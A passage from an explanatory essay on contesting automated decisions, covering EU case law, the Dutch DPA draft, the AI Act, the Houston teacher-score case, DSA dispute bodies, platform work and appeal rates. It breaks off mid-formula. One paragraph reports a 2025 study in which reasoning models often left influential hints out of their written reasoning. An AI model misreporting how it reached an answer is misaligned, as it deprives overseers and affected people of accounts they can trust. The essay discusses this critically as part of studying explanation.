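On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice gave CK part of this. The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied", concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. It must do so even when the procedure is complex. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand it. For profiling like CK's, the Court suggested that it may be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed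 the result, which is a counterfactual. If the agency had used a different profile for the phone company, it would have to give her access to that profile and explain the difference.

According to the Court, the main purpose of the information is to enable people to express their point of view and contest the decision. The counterfactual serves this purpose rather badly. The claimant at the benefits office would do better to ask for the "principles actually applied", since one of them is that the office counts everybody at an address. She would still have to find out for herself that not everybody there counts under the statute, because the ruling requires an explanation but not a justification.

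The Court held that a controller that claims information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. A state cannot decide the outcome of this weighing in advance, as Austrian law had done by excluding access, as a rule, wherever it would compromise a business secret.

The same procedure applies where an explanation would reveal other people's data, as it could in the claimant's case. Her brother's wages are his personal data, and the office might cite his privacy as a reason not to show them to her. It should then look for a way to inform her without harming him. For example, it could write that it counted the wages of another adult at her address but leave out the amount, which would still give her a ground for contesting the decision.

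Metikoš, in *Dun & Bradstreet*, calls the ruling a pyrrhic victory because it excludes in-depth technical information and puts people through a burdensome balancing procedure. This criticism is stronger for credit scores than for benefits, because a benefits claimant can argue about the statute without the source code, while CK might well have needed the formula to show that the credit agency had not done what it claimed. *Going beyond computer says no* (2026) adds that the Court left open what counts as "meaningful", and proposes borrowing standards from computer science and from American standards agencies.

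### The Dutch draft and Article 86

In draft guidelines of 21 April 2026, on which it consulted until 26 May, the Dutch data protection authority tried to specify what organisations should explain about automated decisions. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), under the draft organisations should always give a general explanation, usually before the decision, of the categories of data and the overall weight of the factors. On request, they should also give a specific explanation containing the personal data used, the weight of each factor in that decision, intermediate results such as scores, and how the data relate to the outcome.

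The authority recommends presenting this in layers, starting with the decision, its consequences, the person's rights and the most relevant data. It also recommends plain, definite wording and, citing an Amsterdam court, advises against words like "may" and "possibly". In its example, a refused applicant reads that she "scored high on FEAT_1_V.0.1". The authority would rather the lender write that the amount she asked for had the greatest influence. This is clearly better, but it still gives her only a main factor, so she learns little that she could dispute.

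The claimant must request the specific explanation, and the office may in principle take a month to reply, or up to three in complex cases. She can hardly state a ground before she has the explanation, so the office would do better to send it with the suspension. The authority planned to publish its final guidance later in 2026, according to CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, the programme page for a workshop the authority held in May.

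The claimant loses these rights if a caseworker meaningfully reviews the flag, even if the review repeats the mistake about her brother. Article 86 of the AI Act may still help her, because it can apply when a person takes the final decision. It lets people ask an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

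However, like the rest of the AI Act, Article 86 does not cover software that only applies rules written by staff, and it does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. It also does not require the organisation to answer a challenge. The office could perhaps comply by writing that its software flagged the claim and that a caseworker confirmed the household's income was too high. It is doubtful whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before December 2027, when the postponed duties for uses such as benefits begin to apply.

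### Houston's secret scores

An American court considered similar secrecy in 2017, under the constitutional right to due process. From 2011 to 2015, the public school district in Houston, Texas, rated teachers partly with EVAAS, a statistical program from the software company SAS. The program compared the progress of a teacher's pupils on standardised tests with the state average. Test results made up half of a teacher's appraisal for most of this period, and the district aimed to remove at least 85% of the teachers whose scores marked them as ineffective. The teachers' union sued the district.

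The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) records that SAS kept its algorithms for scoring teachers secret even from the school district, which did not verify the scores. The teachers' expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could and still failed to reproduce the scores. The district also told teachers that it would not recalculate any individual score, because it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district and other teachers' scores might change. The judge inferred that each score was only as reliable as all the others, so a teacher facing dismissal could not verify her score without everyone's data.

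The judge relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests after the laboratory had destroyed their urine samples. They had received a description of the laboratory's methods and could question its director, but the appeal court held that they were entitled to test the samples themselves. The Houston teachers likewise had general information about the program but no way to test their own results. The district objected that the Constitution did not entitle the teachers to put SAS out of business by publishing its secrets. The judge agreed, but concluded that "the proper remedy is to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

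The Houston rule is stricter than the European approach, under which a judge may inspect the secret and tell the person only part of it. CK has to trust that the court has checked properly. In Houston, the district could keep the supplier's secrets but could not dismiss people based on scores they had no means of testing. The Houston rule seems preferable for public offices, which can choose not to buy software they are not allowed to explain. It is harder to apply to a private lender, since American due process binds only the state.

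The judge, however, rejected the teachers' claim that the scores were an irrational measure of good teaching, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". So the teachers could demand to check the data and the calculation, but could not dispute the rule that low scores meant poor teaching. Education Week (2017) reports that the method put teachers of pupils still learning English at risk of lower scores. Making the calculation fully transparent would not have removed that risk.

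The judge only refused to dismiss the due process claim before trial, so the ruling was not a final judgment. The parties settled that October. According to the union's announcement, which the education historian Diane Ravitch (2017) reposted, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that they could not independently test or challenge. The American Federation of Teachers expected the agreement to end such dismissals in practice, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

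### Gaming, complexity and invented reasons

Organisations also worry that people will use explanations to cheat. The Dutch draft allows a controller to limit an explanation where the risk is concrete and demonstrable, but not to withhold it altogether. The controller must then tell the person that it has left something out and why, and that they can complain to the authority and go to court.

The risk depends on what the office discloses. The income limit is in the statute, and a claimant who responds to it by actually earning less becomes eligible, which is not cheating. But the house moves are only a sign of possible fraud, and someone who knows about them can avoid the flag without becoming more honest. An office might reasonably keep such signs from claimants while it uses them only to choose which files to check. If it stops a payment, it should base that decision on reasons it is willing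 to state. It could still show the secret signs to a regulator, who can check whether any are unlawful.

Another objection is that some models are too complex for anybody to explain. The Dutch authority largely agrees, as it sees no technique that yet explains opaque models well enough. It concludes that an organisation must establish before deployment whether it can meet its duty to explain. Buijsman (2026) argues in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that what matters is being able to explain decisions, which can be possible even when opaque systems support them. The benefits office could let an opaque model pick out files and have a caseworker decide each one under the statute. But this works only where the caseworker has a rule to apply. A lender that refuses people because a model predicts they will default has no separate reason to give.

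Such a lender could at least disclose how uncertain the prediction is. Freiesleben and colleagues note that developers could usually have trained many other models that fit the data equally well but give different predictions for individuals. Suppose a lender trains 100 such models, and 60 would refuse an applicant while 40 would accept her. If her data warrant a refusal, 40 models are wrong about her, and if they warrant a loan, 60 are. A model chosen at random from the 100 therefore has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her. She can use this figure without understanding any of the models, and a lender that insists on its refusal would have to explain why it trusts the model it happened to choose.

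Language models raise the opposite problem, because they readily generate reasons that may not be the real ones. The Dutch authority does not accept a language model's description of how it reached an output as an explanation. A model asked for the square root of 9 may output 3 and add that 3 times 3 is 9, which is a good reason for the answer but does not show how the model reached it.

In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested whether two models that write out their reasoning before answering include what influenced their answers. They added hints to the questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the answer. The hint appeared in the written reasoning in about 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% for DeepSeek R1. Newer models may do better, but an office cannot assume that a fluent explanation includes what influenced the result.

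If a language model misreports how it reached a decision, that damages a justification less than an explanation. If the model writes that the statute counts a brother's wages, the claimant can look up the statute and judge the argument without knowing what went on inside the model. An unlawful influence is harder to detect, since a model biased against foreign surnames could still cite a valid rule and a genuine wage record. The office can check for such bias by rerunning the claim with a different surname, several times if the answers vary, and comparing the results. Without relying on the model's own account, that test shows whether a different surname would have changed the outcome, and the office could include the result in the letter.

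## The procedure between the person and the organisation

The claimant who lives with her brother now knows that the office counted his wages and that it thinks the statute allows this. To get her payment back, she has to object through a procedure, and controllers usually write these procedures themselves. After its caseworker's review, the benefits office stopped 628 payments, 388 of them wrongly. How many of those 388 people get their money back depends largely on how the office designed the procedure.

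### From the letter to an outside body

The office can give notice before it stops a payment or afterwards. *Designing for Contestation* describes good practice under Australian administrative law as warning people that a decision is likely to go against them and letting them respond first. A warning lets the claimant raise the question of her brother's wages while she can still pay the rent, but the office would save a payment by giving notice afterwards whenever the flag is right. Notice of either kind does little good if the letter sits in an online account she never opens, or doesn't explain how to object. Lyons and colleagues cite reports by the AI Now Institute, an American research group, that US states using algorithms had failed to tell people about decisions, explained them badly or given too little information about appeals.

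Time limits can apply to the claimant or the office. A short deadline for the claimant lets the office close its files, but someone who first has to find an adviser may miss it. A deadline for the office matters more to a person without income. Under the GDPR, the office has one to three months to respond, as it does for a request for an explanation. An office can shorten the claimant's time by dating its letters a week before it posts them, and extend its own by restarting the clock each time it asks for another document.

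The claimant then has to state her grounds and send her evidence. The office can quickly sort forms that list reasons to choose from. The list might well include a wage record that belongs to somebody else, but probably not a misreading of the statute, so the claimant with the brother would have to tick "other". A free-text letter lets her make her argument but takes longer to read. Either way, the step is pointless if nobody passes her text and documents to the person who decides.

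Suspensive effect determines who goes without money while the office considers the challenge. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that welfare recipients were entitled to a hearing before their payments stopped, because an eligible person might otherwise have nothing to live on while waiting. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court let the government stop disability benefits first and hold the hearing afterwards. It weighed what the person stood to lose, the risk of error and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the cost to the government. It noted that disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on need. This test would count against the benefits office, since its claimants have low incomes and 62% of its suspensions are wrong. Even so, a rule that keeps payments going may achieve little if the office warns that it will reclaim the money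 from anyone who loses, because a cautious claimant may then prefer to go without.

The office must also choose who hears the challenge. The caseworker who confirmed the flag is the cheapest choice because she already knows the file. But *Fair and Responsible AI* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2020) summarises research on procedural justice which found that people consider an appeal less fair when the same person decides it again. A colleague is a better choice only if she may depart from the manual and reads the claimant's letter before the first caseworker's note.

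The burden of proof decides who loses when the file is unclear. Suppose the office suspects that the brother is really the claimant's partner. Unless the office has to produce evidence of a relationship, she must prove that none exists, which is hard. An office can formally accept the burden but avoid it by treating the software's flag as sufficient evidence. Australia's Robodebt scheme put the burden on welfare recipients, who had to find payslips that were often several years old to disprove a debt the software had calculated.

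A reasoned answer takes staff time, but it lets the claimant decide whether to take her case further. Organisations most often make this step meaningless by sending a template that repeats the original letter. A reply has not answered her objection if it could also have gone to someone with a completely different one.

If the claimant wins her challenge, the office can restore only her future payments, or it can also pay arrears and cover the late fees on her rent. In Australia, according to *Designing for Contestation*, a merits review can replace the decision with a new one, whereas a court that finds the process unlawful can only order the agency to decide again. If the office repays the claimant but leaves her brother's wages in the calculation, the software will flag her again a month later.

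Finally, she may be able to take the dispute to a court, a tribunal or an ombudsman. Cost, time and ignorance of their rights keep many people from going to court, as Lyons and colleagues note, so a cheaper body helps the claimant more. If she can take the dispute to one of these bodies only after the office has ruled on her challenge, and the office has no deadline, it can block this route by leaving her letter unanswered.

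### Firm rules and open standards

Article 22 of the GDPR settles very few of these choices. The official guidance suggests an internal review, but nothing specifies how the controller must conduct it. The law could instead set out a detailed procedure. Kaminski and Urban classify legal procedures by whether the law sets firm rules or an open standard that somebody has to interpret, and by whether it governs only the procedure or also gives the person a substantive right, meaning a legal test for who ought to win. This produces four types, each with an existing example.

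| | Procedure only | Procedure and a substantive right |
|---|---|---|
| Firm rules | US copyright takedowns | US credit card billing disputes |
| Open standard | GDPR right to contest | EU "right to be forgotten" |

The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 lets a platform avoid liability if it removes material when a copyright owner complains. The user can send a counter-notice, after which the platform must generally restore the material within 10 to 14 working days unless the owner goes to court. The platform never has to decide who is right. The user must also give a name and address, accept the jurisdiction of a federal court and make a statement under penalty of perjury. These requirements are enough to put off many people with a good case.

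The Fair Credit Billing Act of 1974 also sets deadlines but specifies more about the outcome. A cardholder has 60 days after the bill to dispute a charge in writing. The card company must acknowledge the letter within 30 days and resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, up to a maximum of 90 days. Meanwhile, the cardholder can withhold the disputed amount, and the company may not try to collect it or report it as overdue. The Act lists what counts as a billing error, such as a charge for goods that never arrived, so both sides know what can be disputed.

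Under the right to be forgotten, a person can ask a search engine company to remove links to outdated or irrelevant information about them. The company weighs that person's privacy against the public's interest in finding the page. The right gives people a substantive claim, but the company largely designs the procedure and makes the first judgement.

Firm rules help people without a lawyer, because anyone can tell whether 60 days have passed, and a regulator can check from the records whether an office met its deadlines. But a deadline that suits a disputed charge for a toaster may be too short for a dispute about who lives in a household, and an office under time pressure may reject claims by template to meet it. Open standards can adapt to cases that the legislature didn't foresee, but the organisation under challenge interprets them first, and it saves money if it reads them narrowly.

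The procedure can use firm rules for some steps and case-by-case judgment for others. Firm rules work well for notice, deadlines and payment during the dispute, which affect all claimants in much the same way. Whether a claimant's ground is good depends on the statute and her circumstances, and a checklist can hardly decide a question such as undue hardship. Lawmakers can also let the claimant win by default if the office misses its deadline, which gives the office a reason to hire enough staff. Card companies face a weaker penalty, since one that breaks the billing rules can lose its right to collect up to 50 dollars of the disputed amount.

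### Content moderation under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act gives users two ways to contest a platform's decision to remove a post or suspend an account. Platforms often make these decisions by software, and they must give reasons for them. Unless the platform is a small firm, it must also give the user at least six months to complain free of charge, and it may not decide the complaint by software alone. The user can also take the dispute to an outside body certified by a national regulator. Prompt Media's *Cum te poți apăra, fără să mergi în instanță* (2026), a Romanian guide for users, explains that these bodies normally have 90 days to answer, or 180 in complicated cases, and that their decisions do not bind either side. Romania has no such body, but its residents can use those in other member states.

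The internal route handles far more cases than the outside bodies. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed against 165 million decisions in the Act's first two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them. The outside bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, though they have grown quickly since. According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), this one body, based in Ireland, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, about half of them within its scope.

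| Who decided | Period | Cases | Result for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms themselves | First two years of the Act | 165 million | 30% reversed |
| Outside bodies, on the Commission's count | January to June 2025 | Over 1,800 | 52% of closed cases overturned |
| Appeals Centre Europe, after seeing the content | April 2025 to March 2026 | 2,907 | 59% overturned |
| Appeals Centre Europe, by default | April 2025 to March 2026 | 7,378 | All overturned |

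None of these percentages is the platforms' overall error rate. People mostly appeal when they think they have a good case, and the Appeals Centre's figures include users who wanted somebody else's post removed. It overturned the platform in 63% of those cases, and in 52% of cases where users wanted their own content back.

The Appeals Centre asks the platform for the disputed content, and if nothing arrives within 30 days, it may decide for the user without seeing it. It has made 7,378 of these default decisions. The rule puts the burden of proof on the platform, which holds the evidence. But losing has little consequence for the platform, because it does not have to carry out the decision. Users with suspended accounts did worst, and many still have no account despite a ruling in their favour. By the end of March 2026, the Centre had been able to review fewer than 150 of the more than 5,000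 disputes over suspended accounts within its scope. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of the more than 4,600 such disputes about Facebook and Instagram.

A default ruling doesn't show that the user was right, either. When the Centre saw the content behind a suspension, it overturned the platform's decision in only 35% of cases. If those cases were typical, which nobody can tell, the platforms would have won about two-thirds of the suspension disputes by sending in the evidence. Some platforms may fail to send it because of incompetence. The Centre reports that platforms sometimes cannot find the content, and Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, observe that some platforms struggle to trace their own decisions from start to finish.

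How much a favourable decision helps the user therefore depends on the platform. Eder and colleagues use figures from User Rights, a certified body in Berlin where some of them work. The final status of the disputed content matched the body's decision in almost 90% of TikTok cases but only about 13% of cases involving Meta's platforms. Some disputes end before a decision, because User Rights first sends the user's explanation to the platform. Platforms gave way at that point in 35.8% of completed cases, though one did so in more than half and another in only about 2%. A benefits office could copy this step at little cost, since many mistakes are obvious once somebody reads the claimant's letter.

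People disagree about who should pay. The Act lets outside bodies charge users a small fee, refundable if they win. According to Cullen International's *Digital Services Act certification process for out of court dispute settlement bodies* (2024), the platform covers the body's reasonable fees, and a user who loses pays the platform's expenses only if they acted in bad faith. All eleven certified bodies are now free for users. Users choose which body hears their case, so a body that charges them loses customers. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, think this arrangement rewards quantity over quality. They point to a laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec in which participants played a game simulating content moderation. An outside dispute procedure made the platform's decisions more accurate, but its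 rulings were binding and users paid a noticeable fee, refunded only if they won.

The argument is partly persuasive, since bodies that earn more from each extra dispute may not discourage weak ones. But Sullivan and colleagues work with an industry partnership whose members pay the bills, and the Act departed from the experiment in two ways at once. Platforms that can ignore a ruling would have little reason to moderate more accurately even if users paid. A fee would clearly be wrong for a benefits claimant, because someone whose income has stopped cannot spend ten euros as easily as an influencer can. Requiring her to state a ground would screen out weak challenges and burden her less.

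Speed would also be a problem. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to decide a dispute, and at that pace the claimant would miss two payments. The European Commission is reviewing the system. The external *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, which it published on 13 November 2026, finds that the system works but has trouble in five areas, including the exchange of case information and the implementation of decisions. The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026) reports that a wider evaluation of the Act should be complete by November 2027.

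### Decisions about platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 applies to people who work through apps such as Uber or Deliveroo, about 43 million by the Commission's estimate. Its rules on software cover the self-employed as well as employees. Unlike the Digital Services Act, it requires a person, rather than software, to make the initial decision to suspend or close a worker's account or end the contract.

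The worker then has a right to a written statement of reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and can ask the platform to review the decision. The platform must give a precise, substantiated reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of making it, or pay compensation if it can no longer be corrected. The platform must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, if necessary by changing the software or no longer using it.

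| Step | Digital Services Act | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|
| First decision | Software may take it | A person must take it for suspensions and dismissals |
| Reviewer | Not software alone | A person |
| Time for the organisation to answer | "Timely" | Two weeks |
| Effect while the dispute lasts | The decision stands | The decision stands |
| Remedy | Reversal | Correction or compensation |
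| Outside route | Certified bodies with non-binding decisions, or a court | Courts and national authorities |

The directive is stronger on nearly every step. Two weeks is short enough to matter to a driver who lives on each week's fares, and the duty to compensate gives the platform a reason to avoid mistakes. But neither law keeps the account open during the dispute, and the directive leaves out workers who count as "business users" under an older EU regulation on online platforms. According to Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026), once the facts raise a presumption of employment, the platform has to disprove it. The directive gives no such presumption to a driver who disputes a suspension by saying that she did not commit fraud.

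Uber's drivers would have had a much simpler case under these rules. In Amsterdam they had to establish that software alone had decided, whereas the directive's right to an explanation and a review also covers decisions that software only supports. A platform could still make the procedure meaningless by having one employee sign every deactivation and another sign every reply without properly reviewing them. The directive is meant to prevent this by requiring the people who oversee the systems to have competence, training and the authority to override decisions, and by protecting them from dismissal for using that authority.

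For most workers these rights do not exist yet. Member states had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026, and only four met the deadline (Stawiska, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, 2026). *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (444.hu, 2026) names them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, and adds that about ten others had finished consultations or published plans. A few more, including Sweden and the Czech Republic, had met parts of the directive. Human Rights Watch (*EU*, 2026) counted eight countries, including Germany, that had not published a draft by late November.

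A directive generally cannot be enforced against a private company until a state has turned it into national law, so a suspended driver in Berlin cannot yet demand a reply within two weeks. She can still rely on Article 22 of the GDPR if software alone suspended her. The Commission can take governments that miss the deadline to the Court of Justice, which may fine them, but this is slow and does not help the driver in the meantime. Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute, quoted in Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026), does not consider the delay especially serious in countries with recent or upcoming elections. She is more worried that some governments, particularly the Czech one, may use the new law to weaken existing protections.

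### What people think of appeals

Several experiments have tested which features make people accept a procedure. In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (2020), Kristen Vaccaro (not the Vaccaro of the meta-analysis on human–AI combinations), Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios ran a large online experiment about content moderation. Participants considered an unfavourable decision by an algorithm, with one of several appeal designs or with no appeal. They rated how fair, accountable and trustworthy the decision was and how much control they felt. None of the appeal designs produced better ratings than having no appeal.

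What people wrote in their appeals may partly explain this. They disputed the decision, but they also questioned the purpose of moderating content, objected to any use of automation, and complained that the whole system was inconsistent. An appeal that can only restore one post cannot satisfy someone who objects to how the platform runs. A benefits office that only let people appeal by ticking reasons on a list would never learn of such objections.

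In a 2023 study, Mireia Yurrita and colleagues asked 267 people to judge an imagined loan decision. They varied whether the applicant received an explanation, whether a person oversaw the decision and whether the applicant could contest it. Explanations made people feel better informed, and the chance to contest made the procedure seem fairer, but the researchers found no evidence that human oversight made a difference. Participants' comments also showed tensions, such as between wanting a person involved and wanting a quick decision.

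The two results may be compatible. People may expect a lender to take an appeal seriously and a social media company to ignore it. The title of the 2020 paper, taken from a participant's remark, suggests this. If so, an appeal button does little to improve how people see an organisation they already distrust.

In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Henrietta Lyons and colleagues asked people to choose between review procedures that differed in who carried out the review, how it was done and how long it took. Participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result, and rated a human review in which they could take part as the fairest. Their reasons included a better chance of winning and of having their situation properly understood. This fits the Yurrita study if people value a person who listens to their objection more than one who supervises the software in the background.

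All these experiments measure perceptions, mostly of imagined decisions. An office could train its reviewers to be courteous, earn high ratings from everyone who appeals and still leave most of its mistakes uncorrected, because most of the people it has wronged never appeal.

### How few people appeal, and the 388

American health insurers have to report how often they refuse to pay and what happens afterwards, and KFF, a health policy research organisation, analyses the data. In 2023, insurers selling plans through the federal marketplace HealthCare.gov refused about 19% of in-network claims. Patients appealed against fewer than 1% of these refusals, and insurers reversed 44% of the refusals that were appealed. In Medicare Advantage, the private plans for older Americans, insurers refused about 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance that year. Patients or their doctors appealed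 against 11.7% of these refusals, and insurers reversed nearly 82% of those appealed, in whole or in part.

Not all of these refusals are automated. Some come from the insurer's doctors, some from software that checks codes, and others reflect missing paperwork or treatment the plan doesn't cover. The figures still show that a high success rate on appeal reveals little about the cases nobody appeals. In Medicare Advantage, about 90% of refusals stood, nearly all because nobody challenged them. The refusals that people did challenge were probably less justified than the rest, so it would be wrong to assume that 82% of all refusals were mistaken.

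Suppose 10% of the benefits office's 388 wrongly suspended claimants contest the decision, and 70% of them win. The first rate is close to the Medicare Advantage appeal rate, and the second is between the success rates for the two kinds of plan. About 39 people contest, and about 27 of them get their payments back. The other 12 lose and 349 never contest, so 361 eligible people remain without their payments.

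| | People who contest | Share who win | Put right | Still wrongly suspended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The office's example | 39 | 70% | 27 | 361 |
| At HealthCare.gov rates | At most 4 | 44% | 2 | 386 |
| At Medicare Advantage rates | 45 | 82% | 37 | 351 |

The insurers' appeal rates include people who were correctly refused, and wrongly suspended claimants might well appeal more often. But even at much higher rates, most of the mistakes would remain.

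The office would restore more payments by getting more people to contest than by improving its rulings. If its reviewers made no mistakes, all 39 people who contest would win, but the other 349 would still be without their payments. If half of the 388 contested and the reviewers ruled as they do now, about 136 would win. To encourage challenges, the office could enclose a reply form that already shows the income it counted and asks whether each amount is right. It could also telephone those who don't answer, accept challenges from welfare advisers, and keep paying until it has ruled. An organisation that wants few challenges can do the opposite at every step without breaking any rule in Article 22.

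A manager who looked only at the results would find little to worry about. If the 240 ineligible claimants objected at the same rate as the eligible ones and all of them lost, the office would receive about 63 challenges a month and reverse 27 suspensions. That is just over 4% of the 628 suspensions, when 62% should be reversed.

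## Where intervention can be built into a system

At the benefits office, challenges to suspensions correct about 27 mistakes each month and leave 361 in place. Staff made most of the choices behind those mistakes long before any claimant was notified, when they decided to use software, told it what to look for, gave it data and set a threshold. People can still intervene at each of these points, and an early change affects every claimant, while a successful appeal usually affects only one.

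| Point in the system's life | What a person can still change | Example at the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Conception | Whether to automate at all | Check a random sample of claims by hand instead |
| Target | What the software predicts | Predict who is ineligible under the statute, not whom caseworkers suspended in the past |
| Data | Which records it uses and what they mean | Record which adults in a household are partners |
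| Rules and threshold | How data become a flag | Ignore house moves, or raise the cut-off |
| Routing | Which cases go to a person | Send 240 of the 725 flags to a caseworker |
| Reviewer's screen | What the reviewer sees, and in what order | Show the file before the score |
| Moment of effect | When the decision starts to bite | Keep paying until somebody has read the file |
| Appeal | The result in one case | Restore the payment with arrears |
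| Updating | The model and its rules while they run | Rewrite the income rule when the law changes |
| Shutdown | Whether it goes on running, and what remains | Keep the records so that people can still contest old decisions |

The target is probably the easiest of these to overlook. Suppose the office trains its software on five years of old files to predict which claims caseworkers stopped. Those caseworkers used the manual that misstates the statute, so they stopped payments to people who lived with a working brother or sister. The software learns to repeat this error, and it does well in testing because the test answers come from the same files. Moving the threshold afterwards only changes how many of these claimants it flags.

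An office that shuts down its screening software needs another way to screen claims from that day, or it has to pay every claim for a while. If it also deletes the old model and its data, it can't explain an earlier suspension to somebody who contests it later.

### Contestable AI by design

Almada's argument that people need a way to contest at every stage has since become a design framework. Alfrink and colleagues, who studied Amsterdam's camera cars, built that study around a framework that some of them had earlier drawn from the research literature. They call a system contestable if it is open and responsive to human intervention throughout its life and sets up a procedural relationship between decision subjects and the people who control it. The framework lists five features of such a system:

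- safeguards that limit what the software can do on its own;
- controls with which staff, and sometimes decision subjects, can correct an output or add context to it;
- explanations, including a justification of the decision;
- channels through which people can request human review and state their disagreement;
- tools with which outsiders can examine the whole system, such as documentation and performance figures.

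The framework adds six practices for the organisation. Before development, the organisation should assess likely harms and make contestability a condition for accepting the finished product. It should let affected people argue about how the software will represent them, which the framework calls an "agonistic" approach, after the Greek word for a contest. It should check quality during development and again after launch, train users to understand the system's weaknesses, and submit to third-party oversight.

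The list is useful mainly because it stops designers from treating contestability as a complaint form added at the end. But it comes from mostly theoretical papers, and nobody had validated it when the camera-car study began. It also doesn't rank its items, so an office with money for only one gets no help choosing between a better explanation, a better screen for the caseworker and a meeting with claimants. These may differ greatly in how many mistakes they prevent.

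Almada's own proposals in *Human intervention in automated decision-making* focus more on the early stages. When a system covers thousands of people, they can't all take part in its design, so he suggests involving representative samples or organisations that speak for them. He also wants organisations to compare how well decisions turn out with and without human intervention. He suggests using an outside algorithm to review decisions, which could refer any disagreement with the original algorithm to a person.

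At the benefits office, ten claimants and two welfare advisers would very likely notice the problem with the brother's wages before launch. The office would lose nothing by listening and could correct the rule in an afternoon. If the same group objected to the threshold, the dispute would be about values, and the office could hear the objection and still leave the threshold unchanged.

People without technical training also need a way to see how a system works. *I think this is fair* (2025) reports a study in which participants used a prototype to examine a credit-rating model. A bar chart showed how heavily the model weighed each feature, and a diagram showed how the features influenced one another. Participants selected and ranked features, and could pick one to check the model's fairness with respect to it. Like the scoring formula, such a chart could show a claimant that house moves count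 against her, but not that the office has misdefined "household".

### What Amsterdam's civil servants said

Alfrink and colleagues tested the framework by showing it to people who would have to carry it out. They made a short animated video about an imaginary camera car that detects rubbish in the street, based on a real pilot in Amsterdam. In the video, people avoid public spaces because they feel watched, collectors take away objects that aren't rubbish, and the model goes out of date, so waste piles up in places where no truck is sent. Residents then get an explanation, contact the city, discuss the problem with an official and agree on what to do. The city responds by deleting personal data before transmission, having a person check the images and updating the model regularly.

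Between May and September 2022 the researchers individually interviewed 17 of the city's civil servants who worked with AI and showed them the video. Ten worked in urban innovation and research, so the group was probably more open to such ideas than the average official. Most sympathised with the aim, but from their answers the researchers identified 13 obstacles, which concern participation, democratic control and the city's capacity.

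Some residents wrongly believed that the parking cars recorded images of people in the street. Officials can misunderstand software too. One said colleagues talked about an overlap score of 0.8, which measures how well detected shapes match real ones, as if it meant 80% accuracy.

Several officials also worried about what they called reporting inequality. Residents of affluent neighbourhoods report stray rubbish more often than others and so get better service, which was one reason for trying camera cars. If the city changed its software whenever somebody complained, the same residents would get more influence over it. Others replied that a change prompted by one complaint is fine if it benefits most people. At the benefits office, the second view seems right about the brother's wages, since correcting the rule helps everyone in that position, whether or not they wrote in. The worry is more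 serious where residents compete for something limited, such as a place on a truck's route.

Sixteen of the 17 raised democratic control. Politicians are accountable to voters but often know too little about the software to debate it, and the developers who understand it are not accountable to anyone outside. Officials also said that when a newly elected government changes policy, the rules in existing software don't automatically change with it. A benefits office could therefore keep applying a repealed income limit for months without anyone having decided to.

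Money and contracts limit what the city can do even when officials want to do more. A tender typically lasts three years, so if the city learns that it should have asked for more transparency, it has to wait for the next one. A successful pilot can take three to five years to become part of daily work. One official compared contestability to freedom of information requests, where staff were two years behind. The city's fault-reporting system took reports from its own reviewers but not directly from residents. The law already required a person to take part in enforcement, and the researchers concluded that the city kept that person there more to comply than to catch mistakes.

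The study shows how officials reacted to a video. It includes no interviews with residents and does not show how a contestable system performs. Still, the obstacles it reports are specific enough to be credible, and most of them involve budgets, contracts and departments, so a better interface would not remove them.

### Sending some cases to a person

An office that can't read every file has to choose which ones to read. Computer scientists call one family of methods "learning to defer": a model either decides a case itself or passes it to a person. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, write the loss that such a system tries to minimise in this form:

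*L* = 1[*f*(*x*) ≠ *y*] · 1[*s*(*x*) = 0] + (*α* · 1[*h* ≠ *y*] + *δ*) · 1[*s*(*x*) = 1]

Here *x* is the data on a case, *y* the right answer, *f*(*x*) the software's answer and *h* the person's. The selector *s*(*x*) is 1 if the case goes to the person and 0 if the software decides. The symbol 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The number *α* sets how much a human mistake counts, and *δ* is the penalty for asking the person. Most researchers set *α* to 1 and *δ* to 0, in which case *L* counts the mistakes of whoever decided.

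Suppose people can take at most a share *β* of the cases, which at the office is 240/725, or about a third. The best rule then sends a case to a person when

P(software wrong | *x*) − P(person wrong | *x*) > *τ*

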